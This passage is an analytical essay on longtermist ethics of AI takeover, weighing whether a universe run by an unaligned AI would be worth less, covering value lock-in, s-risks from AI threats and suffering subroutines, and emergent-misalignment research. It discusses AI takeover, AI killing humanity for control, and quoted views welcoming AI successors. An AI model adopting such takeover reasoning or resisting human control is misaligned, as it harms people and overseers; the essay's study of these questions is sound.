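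The person-affecting calculation can also lead to terrible conclusions. A critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper objected that it seems to justify killing 97 percent of people to extend the lives of the other 3 percent. The arithmetic supports this, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people now expect on average. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy and leaves out how the gains are distributed. His later models give less weight to extra years in lives that are already long, which makes such trades less attractive but does not rule them out.

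A better defence of both views is to separate the value of an outcome from what people may do to achieve it. Someone can believe that a populated universe would be far better than an empty one and still refuse to kill anyone to achieve it. Utilitarians cannot easily take this position, but Bostrom notes that views combining utilitarianism with other moral principles may reach different conclusions from his. But a rule against killing does not settle the case of the buttons, because the person who chooses the second one fails to save people rather than killing them. Giving the total view only limited weight among several moral views would help more, since no single number could then outweigh everything else.

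The interests of present and future people also overlap considerably. Reducing the risk of extinction by AI by one percentage point saves 80 million people alive today in expectation, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone else. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, waiting is better for the first seven years whether or not future people are counted, but the two views give different answers for the next 76.

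## Would a universe run by the AI be worth less?

An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation on Earth, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably keep running, and it might build its own civilisation and settle other galaxies. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls this a replacement catastrophe. He considers it an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people alive today, but a local and short-term one, because intelligent life from Earth could still spread through the universe. Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed compares a settled universe with an empty one, so Barnett thinks that the argument, as it stands, does not apply to AI.

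Without the astronomical numbers, Barnett compares the present lives that delaying AI would save with those that would be lost during the delay. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The ten-point cut would save 800 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, far more than the 62 million who die in a year. The one-point cut would save only 80 million, while about 620 million people die in ten years at the present rate, and he thinks faster medical progress might save many of them.

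Barnett is right about the 2003 argument, but Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe also covers futures in which intelligent life survives and wastes most of its potential. The contrast with the asteroid is also less sharp than it looks, because an asteroid would probably lead to a replacement too, only more slowly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this region at about 50 percent. If both chances are 50 percent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases.

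An AI disaster might also leave neither people nor working AI. A commenter on Barnett's essay points out that someone could use AI to design a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could keep the power stations running without people.

### How close the two futures would have to be

Another commenter, Denkenberger, replied that the disaster stays local only if the AI's future would be worth almost exactly as much as humanity's. Barnett uses Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10²³ lives for the human future, which counts only biological people in one supercluster at one time. If the AI's future is worth a fraction f of humanity's, the long-run loss is (1 − f) × 10²³ lives.

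| Worth of the AI's future, compared with the human one | Long-run loss, in lives | Loss as a multiple of today's population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10²³ | 12.5 trillion |
| Half | 5 × 10²² | 6.25 trillion |
| 99% | 10²¹ | 125 billion |
| One part in a billion less | 10¹⁴ | 12,500 |
| One part in 12.5 trillion less | 8 billion | 1 |

Two civilisations with different goals would come that close in value only by an extraordinary coincidence. But the calculation doesn't show which would be better. Suppose someone thinks the AI's future is equally likely to be worth 50 percent more than the human one or 50 percent less. The expected loss is then zero, even though the two outcomes differ enormously. If the same person leans towards the worse result by 51 to 49, the expected loss is 10²¹ lives. Denkenberger's reply therefore shows that the comparison between the two futures matters a great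 deal, but the answer still depends on which way someone leans, even slightly.

### Why an unaligned AI might do as well

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that people who accept the total view have no clear reason to think a universe run by an unaligned AI would be worth less. On that view, aligning AI with human wishes would improve the far future only if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious, or to fill the universe with conscious beings. He finds the evidence for both weak.

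Developers will probably train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same human writing, and whether a system feels anything has no obvious connection to its goals. Even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy achieving it. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who take pleasure in each new paperclip, and he sees no great moral difference between their desire for paperclips and a person's desire for a luxury watch.

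Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett expects most people to spend their wealth on themselves and their families. People often create other conscious beings for some further purpose, such as eating them. Many also want to leave wild land alone, where an AI might build data centres full of contented minds. If human and AI civilisations both made minds mainly as workers, how many of those workers were conscious would depend on costs, which would be similar for both. Barnett concludes that alignment research might add roughly nothing to total well-being in the far future, but he still values it because it protects people alive now.

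A commenter under that essay doubts that most future beings will owe their existence to economic production. The doubt matters because a few people with unusual aims could create most of the value. Suppose people devoted only 1 percent of their galaxies to making lives as good as possible, and each star used that way produced a thousand times as much well-being as one used for ordinary consumption. That 1 percent would supply about 91 percent of the total well-being. An AI that cared nothing for well-being would produce none of that 91 percent, even if all its workers were conscious and fairly content.

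### Leaving out one ingredient

Barnett's case depends on unaligned goals being reasonably close to human ones. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a mind missing just one ingredient of human values could create a future that has lost nearly everything worthwhile. One such mind has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether the discoveries or the friends are real. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

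Some of these ingredients may come with intelligence. An AI that never tried anything new would miss better ways of reaching its goals, and one that could not tell real discoveries from imaginary ones would soon fail. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only as much as it needs to and then repeats the best thing it has found. This seems right over billions of years, if useful knowledge is finite. MacAskill expects an advanced society to approach a point where it has discovered essentially everything it could. After that, an AI that valued novelty only as a means would have no reason to seek it.

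The shared training is a better answer. In the preference experiments described earlier, larger models ranked outcomes more alike, probably because their training texts overlapped. A random goal such as paperclips therefore looks less likely now than it did in 2003, but a distorted human goal remains possible. Barnett quotes Christiano, who thought it no more accurate to compare AIs to children than to companies. Christiano imagined an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. The people who run a company understand human values, but the company can still pursue something else.

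Soares makes a similar point in a story that he and Yudkowsky include in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, an engineer takes comfort in the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then burns everyone on Earth for fuel and fills many galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures never say the same thing twice. Nobody watches the shows, which satisfy drives the AI picked up in training.

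The story shows that a future can be complicated and resemble human life without being worth anything, but not that such a future is likely. How likely it is depends partly on how the ingredients of value combine. If there are ten equal ingredients and their contributions add up, a future that lacks one loses a tenth of its value, but if they multiply, it loses everything. Consciousness seems to multiply, since it is hard to see what friendship or discovery would be worth to beings that felt nothing. Novelty is less clear. Many people would think it a waste to repeat one good experience a billion times, but few would call that as bad as an empty universe.

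### Whether anyone would feel anything

Bostrom called a technologically brilliant future with nobody there to enjoy it "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry comes from a deep confusion, the assumption that biological tissue produces moral value in a way that computers never will. But one can have the worry without assuming this, because even if computers can support consciousness, the particular AI that took over might not be conscious.

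One reason to expect conscious AIs is that evolution may have produced consciousness more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a very simple worm that lived over 530 million years ago, so if octopuses are conscious, their consciousness probably arose separately from ours. Many theories also describe consciousness mainly in terms of what a mind does with information rather than what it is made of. In global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when many parts of the mind can use its content at once, and a computer could plausibly work this way.

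On the other side, octopuses and humans both evolved to survive in dangerous places, and nobody builds AIs that way. Human consciousness may be a by-product of shortcuts in how our brains keep track of themselves, and engineers who want only intelligence might never reproduce those shortcuts. In one thought experiment, a machine acts at random and rewinds time, repeatedly, until the universe is full of paperclips. It would achieve its goal more reliably than any planner, without thinking. Nobody can build such a machine, and real AIs do something much more like reasoning, but the example shows that great power over the world does not by itself require conscious experience.

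Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether a mind could make real discoveries without experiencing anything. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) take seriously the possibility that AIs could deserve moral consideration. They argue that if people create such AIs, it would be extremely difficult to keep control of them without mistreating them.

This uncertainty reduces the expected loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's civilisation would be conscious and as good as ours, and a 50% chance that it would be worthless. The expected loss is then half the value of the human future, or 5 × 10²² lives in the earlier example. It would fall to the scale of the present population only if the person were practically certain that the AI's civilisation would be conscious and as good as ours.

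The AI's consciousness at the time of the takeover may also matter less than it seems. The AI in Soares's story never had feelings, and it let its probes take it apart because that was the most efficient way to put on more shows. A conscious AI with the same goal might make the same decision. Consciousness would last for billions of years only if it was useful or the AI valued it. A commenter under Barnett's 2026 essay adds that AI minds might have experiences only in short bursts, each tied to a task. Those experiences might also be painful, which would make the future worse than one without any consciousness.

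### Welcoming a successor

Some people in the field would accept AI successors more readily. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, once asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He said that humans had succeeded earlier forms of life and that it was "kind of arrogant" to think our form should last forever. The New York Times reported an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over the digital life of the future. A commenter on Barnett's essay asks whether dinosaurs would have called their own extinction bad, even though it may have made room for mammals and eventually people.

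These views are partly reasonable. A life doesn't need human DNA to be worth living, and few people would want the morality of the year 1000, or of today, to govern the universe forever. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with most of this. They say they care about minds that run on transistors and have values quite unlike ours, they want people to build superintelligence one day, and they think it would be dystopian to fix the future to this century's values.

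Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of favouring humans by arguing that most possible minds would not care about other kinds of mind in return. An AI with no interest in other minds would take the resources they needed, and in Soares's story it burns young alien civilisations as well as ours. The two writers compare this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everyone ends up ruled by the intolerant. People who hope for a universe full of strange and varied life therefore have a reason not to give control of it to an AI that doesn't want the same thing.

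*Value is Fragile* argues that calling a successor an improvement requires a standard of improvement, which Yudkowsky thinks exists only in human brains. We regard the rise of mammals as progress partly because we are mammals. People who believe that any wise mind would discover certain moral facts will disagree, but they would also have to show that an unaligned AI would act on those facts.

The idea of AI successors is appealing partly because people confuse whether an AI deserves kindness with whether what it wants would be good. A conscious AI could have a strong claim not to suffer and still want to use the galaxies in terrible ways. Developers could also make AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, which would make it harder to tell which ones deserve it.

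A stricter test is whether people should prefer handing the universe to a particular AI over a gamble with a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth zero, the AI passes only if its future would be worth at least 90 percent as much as the aligned AI's. An AI whose future would be worth a quarter as much falls far short. Some unaligned AIs might pass, such as a civilisation that evolved inside a detailed simulation of the Earth. Its members would have a history much like ours, so it would be hard to explain why they would use the stars worse than we would.

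Even then, waiting has an advantage. If humanity kept control, it could study the question for a thousand years, losing perhaps three thousand galaxies out of 20 billion, and then hand over to a successor it had good reason to trust. An AI that seized control would take away that choice. It would also have killed 8 billion people to take control, which would be evidence that it lacked a general concern for other minds.

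### If people would waste the stars too

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people probably would not make good use of the universe by default. This challenges the standard used so far, a human future in which they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach, and they think very few of the likely futures would qualify.

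Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live in freedom and great happiness, without war and with very little suffering. Even this future could fall far short of the best possible one. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that used the whole Milky Way and no other galaxy would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A larger civilisation might own its digital minds as property and treat them much worse than it could have. Or it might fill the stars with blissful minds that had no friendships and learned nothing, which would be an excellent outcome if only happiness matters but close to a total loss if other things matter too. The people living in these futures might never notice a problem. Slave-owning societies often did not recognise slavery as wrong, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that farming tens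 of billions of animals a year may be a comparable failure today.

Their model multiplies several separate factors, such as the treatment of digital minds and the variety of lives. Suppose there are five, and each is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. The average score on each factor is 0.5, so the expected value of the future is

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

The chance of getting more than half the maximum is about 1 in 1,300. A civilisation that scored a perfect 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth would achieve 5 percent of the maximum.

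Suppose the AI's future would be worth 1 percent of the maximum. The loss would then be 99 percent of the maximum compared with a perfect human future, but about 2 percent compared with the average human future in the model. If the maximum is 10²³ lives, even the smaller loss is about 2 × 10²¹ lives, more than 200 billion times the present population.

The narrower gap matters more for priorities. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival, and the futures in which it survives achieve on average 10 percent of their potential, so the expected value is 8 percent. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making all the surviving futures ideal would raise it to 80 percent. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first, though nobody knows how to achieve it.

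The model's figures depend heavily on its assumption that the factors are independent. A civilisation that thought carefully about one moral question would probably think carefully about the others. If all five scores moved together, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also describing what would happen without a serious, coordinated effort to find the best outcome, and people could make that effort while an AI with no interest in the question would not.

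If value levels off as resources grow, one good galaxy could be nearly as valuable as billions. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that on most views of this kind, a very good future is still hard to reach for another reason. For example, if the value of a future's good parts and the badness of its bad parts are limited separately, they calculate that using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends could keep the future from being mostly great. They find only a narrow range of views on which a very good future is easy to reach, and think those views have serious problems.

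The value of a future run by the AI is fragile too. If the AI's goals reduced the average score on one factor from 0.5 to 0.05, its future would be worth a tenth of the average human one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument therefore lowers the estimated value of both futures but doesn't determine the ratio between them. That ratio depends on whether the AI's mistakes would be worse than ours, and the case that they would be is strongest for an AI that places no value on anyone's experiences.

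Scoring futures against the best possible one can also make them sound bleaker than they are. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren or hollow. Our own world might score no higher even if all its harm and pain were removed. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the assumption that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or worth one specific, very high amount. Many accounts of astronomical stakes rely on that assumption when they compare a flourishing humanity with a universe of paperclips. If the value of human futures varies widely between those extremes, keeping people in control secures only a chance of a very good outcome.

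### Whether the difference would last

As a last fallback, Barnett argues that preventing a takeover might only postpone it. If people kept control for another thousand years and then lost it to AIs anyway, the benefit would be those thousand years of human rule, a very short time compared with the life of a galaxy. He thinks anyone who claims more has to show a permanent and predictable effect on the far future, and that most people would laugh at such a claim about housing policy or a war.

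Denkenberger answered that postponement would have to be certain for this to work. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that preventing a takeover keeps people in control permanently, and the AI's future would be worth half as much as ours, prevention saves 5 × 10¹³ lives in expectation, over 6,000 times the present population. Few people would base a policy on such odds. The argument is much more persuasive if the chance of a lasting effect is 10 percent or more, and MacAskill thinks that AI itself makes such effects fairly likely.

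MacAskill accepts that almost nothing in past politics has lasted, but he compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably and eventually stops with the ball in one slot. Politics has kept changing because rulers die and their heirs want different things, new technologies upset the balance of power, and foreign armies invade. He expects advanced technology to weaken each of these causes. Leaders might live indefinitely or copy their minds, people might design the next generation to share their values, and a single power might have no outside rivals left. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that persists for an extremely long time.

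Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. AGI here means AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution would store a complete mind that understood its goals, keep copies in many places, and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. For a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which would have had no time to change its values. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority. If each copy had a 1 percent chance that its values had drifted, and the copies drifted independently, a majority of eleven would be wrong less than once in a billion decisions. Voting would not reveal a flaw that all the copies shared, so the institution would need other tests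 to find one.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible. They assume that people, or their successors, have learned to align AIs with chosen goals, and that the institution has no serious military or economic rival. Alien civilisations could still overthrow it, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. Some institutions might also reach the same moral conclusions from different starting points, in which case the early choices would matter less.

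An unaligned superintelligence in sole control would meet several of these conditions from the start. It would not age, it could copy itself exactly, and it would have good reason to prevent rebellions. It would still have to ensure that its successors shared its goals, the same problem its makers had failed to solve. It might succeed if it understood its own workings much better than its makers did.

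A commenter in an online discussion of MacAskill's paper objects that settlements around different stars could not stay in close enough contact to avoid diverging. This is a serious problem for any institution that depends on instructions from a capital, but less so for Finnveden and colleagues' design, because each settlement could carry its own copy of the original mind. Even if an AI's colonies did diverge, nothing would return them to human values, so divergence would reduce the long-run loss only if it tended to make the colonies better.

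Lock-in could happen gradually, without perfect technology at first. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those to secure forty. He thinks expansion into space could also cause lock-in if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, since whoever claimed them first could keep them. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how valuable the future could be, and that most of this reduction will come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

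That estimate helps the case against Barnett but makes AI takeover less of a special case. To call a takeover bad in the long run, people have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think they can judge that but can't judge whether a century dominated by the United States would lead to a better far future than one dominated by China. Some will answer that all human societies resemble one another far more than any resembles an AI's. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think human futures could still differ enormously in value.

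The long-run benefit of preventing a takeover therefore depends on what people do with the time they gain. If they use it to set up institutions that keep AI under control and leave room for moral progress, the effect could last as long as the AI's rule would have. If they only put off losing control, Barnett's description is accurate, and the main benefit is extra years of life for people who would otherwise have died.

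## The argument that some outcomes are worse than extinction

An AI's civilisation could contain enough misery to be worse than an empty universe. The comparison of human and AI futures has so far mostly left out this possibility and treated a wasted universe as the worst outcome. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

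### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than that definition. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik guesses that there is about a 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, even with people or their descendants in charge. Tomasik's main moral aim is to reduce suffering, and he left happiness out of this estimate, so a future could fall within the 70 percent and still contain far more joy than pain.

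Tomasik's main reason is the amount of energy available. A civilisation that caught all the light of a star like the Sun would have about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If it used that energy to run minds, total suffering would rise unless those minds suffered 2 billion times less, per unit of energy, than life on a planet like ours. Tomasik accepts that settlers might rescue wild animals on other planets, but he expects the suffering in the settlers' computers to be much greater than any they relieved.

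In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor distinguish s-risks from existential risks. They imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. That future would have ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one and would keep nearly all its value, so the event would not be an existential catastrophe. But the unhappy beings would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by nearly 100 trillion to one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk, but this classification fits only the worse cases.

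Sotala and Gloor distinguish three degrees of severity. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly. In a "net suffering outcome", people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber those with mostly happy ones at some point. In a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones over the whole of history. If happy and unhappy lives count equally, only the pan-generational outcome is certain to be worse than an empty universe.

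Much of their paper is about suffering that a superintelligence could prevent. If no single power were in control, competition might force everyone to use the most productive minds, and Bostrom pointed out that these might be anxious or unhappy. Better technology would also give cruel people more ways to hurt others. A superintelligence with decent values and no rivals could stop both. Avoiding superintelligence would therefore not remove the risk, though a superintelligence powerful enough to prevent suffering everywhere could also cause it everywhere.

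### Suffering as a by-product

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone might still create minds that suffer because they were useful to it. Tomasik argues that an intelligent paperclip maximiser would also need to do scientific research and run mines, factories and power stations, which might require enormous numbers of robots and programs with minds. In animals, pain guides behaviour away from harm. If pain were also the most efficient way to guide a robot, an AI indifferent to suffering would use it. Tomasik calls programs that suffer like this "suffering subroutines".

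Such workers might feel pain without compensating joy. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, through which people gain skills and friends. An AI that directed all its workers centrally might need them to respond in specific ways but not to play or explore. But this is a theory about human emotions, and engineers already build machines that respond in specific ways and presumably feel nothing.

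Experiments could also cause suffering. To predict how people behave, or to estimate how often intelligent aliens evolve, an AI might run simulations so detailed that the people and animals in them were conscious. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime".

All this requires that computers can suffer, that minds that suffer do some job at least slightly better or with fewer resources than minds that don't, and that the AI doesn't care about the suffering. How common the suffering would be depends largely on how simple a suffering mind can be. If basic learning programs can suffer, an AI might create huge numbers of suffering minds without intending to. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, it would be rarer.

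A well-meaning AI could make the same mistake. It might care only about humans and minds very like them. Or it might be a utilitarian that counts every second of delay in settling space as trillions of lost lives. It might then launch probes run by suffering programs because designing programs that don't suffer would take too long.

### Threats between powerful agents

An AI might also deliberately create suffering to force concessions from a rival that cared about preventing it. Carrying out a threat that has already failed usually gains nothing, but threats work only if the other side believes them. An AI could make a threat believable by building a successor that had to carry it out.

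In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives an example of how such commitments can go wrong. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 percent, and neither successor can back down.

DiGiovanni proposes safe Pareto improvements as a remedy. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One kind is a surrogate goal. Before negotiating, an AI that hates suffering could make its successor care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the drawing of a certain pattern. Rivals would then threaten to draw the pattern, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. Another kind is an agreement to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one, although Tomasik lists detailed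 simulations of warfare as a possible source of suffering.

This mechanism requires at least two powerful agents, at least one of which cares about suffering, and they must fail to reach a bargain. A superintelligence with no rivals would have nobody to threaten unless it met aliens. A balance of power among many AIs might protect human property, but it would create more opportunities for extortion. However, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, and mainly worries that early AIs, or the people directing them, might make hasty commitments that rule out these improvements.

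### Almost the right values

An AI that shared most human values would want to fill the galaxies with people, so a single error about how they should live could affect all of them. Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, call this "flawed realization". An AI that wanted only paperclips, by contrast, would have no particular interest in pleasure or pain. They conclude that a small mistake in a plan for utopia could cause much more suffering than goals completely unlike ours.

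The error might come from people's own values. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from history might give too much weight to such views. Or an AI's makers might tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one owner in a million were cruel, cruel people would own about 8,000 planets or galaxies.

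A technical fault could have a similar effect. An AI with a complete description of what people value would aim for whatever they most want to avoid if a single reversed sign made it seek the opposite. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that no small error could direct it towards anything worse than death. But an AI built this way presumably could not create the best futures either.

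For this to happen, developers would have to come close to aligning the AI, make a mistake that affects how its people live, and have no chance to correct it. This outcome may therefore become more likely as alignment research improves, until it can eliminate the remaining mistakes.

### Weighing suffering against happiness

Whether a future with some suffering is worse than extinction depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Let H be the happiness in a future, S the suffering, and w the weight someone gives to suffering. The value of the future is then

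H − wS

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value if both count equally (w = 1) | Value if suffering counts 1,000 times as much (w = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines everywhere that feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly happy, with some suffering | 99 | 1 | 98 | −901 |

The mostly happy future is by far the best of the three with equal weights and by far the worst with the heavier weight. The ranking changes when w passes 99.

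The answer also depends on how much suffering people expect. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, some prominent members of the effective altruism movement estimated that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. If so, even someone who gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness should want that future. Althaus and Gloor think the estimate is much too high. They accept that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, but attribute most of the expected happiness to a few unlikely and extremely good futures. A typical future could therefore be much worse than the average.

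Sotala and Gloor list several reasons for giving suffering extra weight. Some people think helping the worst off matters most, or that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Others think no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. In Epicurean and Buddhist traditions, happiness is largely the absence of suffering, so creating more happy beings adds nothing unless it relieves someone's distress.

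In a 2016 study, most hospital patients with severe illnesses said that conditions such as incontinence, relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed were worse than death. But many of them were presumably imagining these conditions rather than living with them, and the study is little help in comparing one person's misery with another's joy. Many people would accept a painful operation in return for years of good health, which suggests giving suffering a fairly low weight relative to joy, at least when the person who suffers is also the one who benefits.

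The weight given to suffering also affects how good alignment research looks. Suppose a research project turned 10 percent of the futures with unfeeling machines into futures with one unit of happiness each, and another 1 percent into nearly right futures with one unit of suffering each. With equal weights, the project gains 0.09 units on average. Anyone who gives suffering more than ten times the weight of happiness would count it as a loss. Sotala and Gloor still recommend general alignment research, because most human values oppose suffering and an aligned superintelligence could prevent a great deal of it.

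### Would an advanced AI have any use for suffering?

One objection is that an advanced civilisation would no longer need suffering because it would have better ways to achieve its goals. Ben West argued in 2017 that people are "not evil, just lazy". In his view, they farm animals cruelly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated entirely by "gradients of bliss", moving from good states to better ones without ever feeling pain.

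The usual reply is that efficient methods are sometimes cruel. Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI with no concern for suffering would create it for even the slightest benefit. But such an AI would also eliminate suffering for the slightest benefit, so how much it created would depend on whether the most efficient minds suffer. Evolution's reliance on pain is weak evidence that they do, because evolution can only modify existing animals gradually, while a superintelligence could design minds from scratch. The need for experiments might end once the AI had learned everything useful, but it might need workers for as long as it had energy, so suffering among workers is the more serious long-term possibility.

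This objection does not apply to threats or to AIs whose values are nearly right. An AI that makes threats uses suffering because its rival wants to prevent it, and an AI with a flawed idea of utopia might mistake suffering for part of a good life.

### How likely such outcomes are

Even if these mechanisms are possible, they might account for very few of the futures an AI could create. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, and most arrangements of matter feel nothing. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that if civilisations used matter to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible, even a weak preference for kindness would leave more pleasure than pain. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes suffering less likely to outweigh pleasure, but note that someone might create the most intense suffering possible to extort others.

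Althaus and Gloor answer that there are many routes to astronomical suffering, and only one has to happen. Ten independent routes with a 2 percent chance each would give a total chance of about 18 percent. But like the takeover plots discussed earlier, these routes are not independent. All of them require computers that can suffer, and most require an AI that nobody can correct.

Althaus and Gloor admit that the same processes could accidentally create happy minds, but they expect accidental suffering to be more common than accidental good because what people value is complicated and strong suffering may be simple. For example, few people would care much about a few seconds of intense happiness in a mind with no past or future. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets everything that makes a human life good against pain alone. Comparing pleasure alone with pain alone gives less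 reason to expect more of one than the other.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, conducted in February and March 2025, about computers with subjective experience. The median expert gave a 73 percent chance that someone would eventually create them. Fifty-two experts also predicted the collective welfare of these computers ten years after the first one appeared, assuming that it was based on machine learning and appeared by 2040. Their median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Twenty percent expected negative welfare, for reasons that included mistreatment, suffering during training and designs that ignored welfare.

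That 20 percent is a share of experts, not a 20 percent chance of an s-risk. The question covered a single decade, mostly before any expansion into space, and a slightly negative total would fall far short of an astronomical catastrophe. The question was also limited to minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare, which excludes the simplest suffering subroutines. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially important.

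All these estimates rest on very little data. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence on which to base any probability of an AI catastrophe, and recommends other ways of describing the uncertainty. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper listed in the Center's *Research*, considers setting aside consequences that nobody can meaningfully predict, and finds that this would favour helping people in the near future. Unpredictability is a problem for all arguments from astronomical stakes, but it is especially serious here because researchers are unsure even whether space settlement would make things better or worse.

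### The empty universe

A strong focus on suffering can seem to imply that human extinction would be good, since an empty universe contains no pain. Tomasik responds mainly on practical grounds. He thinks someone will probably develop space technology whatever its opponents do, so they should offer to cooperate in return for precautions against suffering. He also puts the chance that expansion into space would reduce suffering at roughly 30 percent, and fears that a hostile campaign would make people despise the whole cause of reducing suffering.

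These are good reasons for cooperation, but they don't show that an empty universe would be worse than a settled one. Someone who finds it unacceptable to prefer an empty universe can give suffering less weight, or believe that killing is wrong whatever it achieves. Althaus and Gloor add that people should be uncertain about their moral views and take other people's hopes for the future seriously.

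Tomasik also considers who else might settle a region of space if humans did not. In one of his examples, aliens would cause one unit of suffering there, while humans who kept their values would cause half a unit. But there is a 50 percent chance that an AI or some other uncaring force takes over humanity's expansion and causes a full unit. The expected suffering from human expansion is 0.75 units, so expansion reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75 percent.

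Under the rough figures used earlier for an asteroid, there is a 75 percent chance that someone else would settle the region. If those successors were no kinder than Tomasik's aliens, even someone who cared only about suffering would have no reason to prefer extinction. All the numbers are guesses, and small changes to them would be enough to make either extinction or survival preferable.

### Current research

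The Center on Long-Term Risk now concentrates on deliberately inflicted suffering. It studies personas, which are groups of personality traits that tend to appear together in a language model, to learn how training might produce spite or sadism. If an AI is going to be unaligned, the Center would prefer that it be indifferent rather than malicious, and that it stay out of space.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by recommending that AI enslave humans, and in some tests up to half of their answers were misaligned. These experiments show that a narrow change in training can have broad and malicious effects, but not that a model would keep such traits as it became more capable, or act on them if it had power.

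Researchers have also found a partial remedy, called inoculation prompting. They instruct the model to show the bad trait during training, then remove the instruction, which makes the model less likely to show the trait in ordinary use. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic found that this can prevent the broader misbehaviour that sometimes follows when models learn to cheat on their tasks. The Center has also studied whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful, but had not published the results by the end of 2025.

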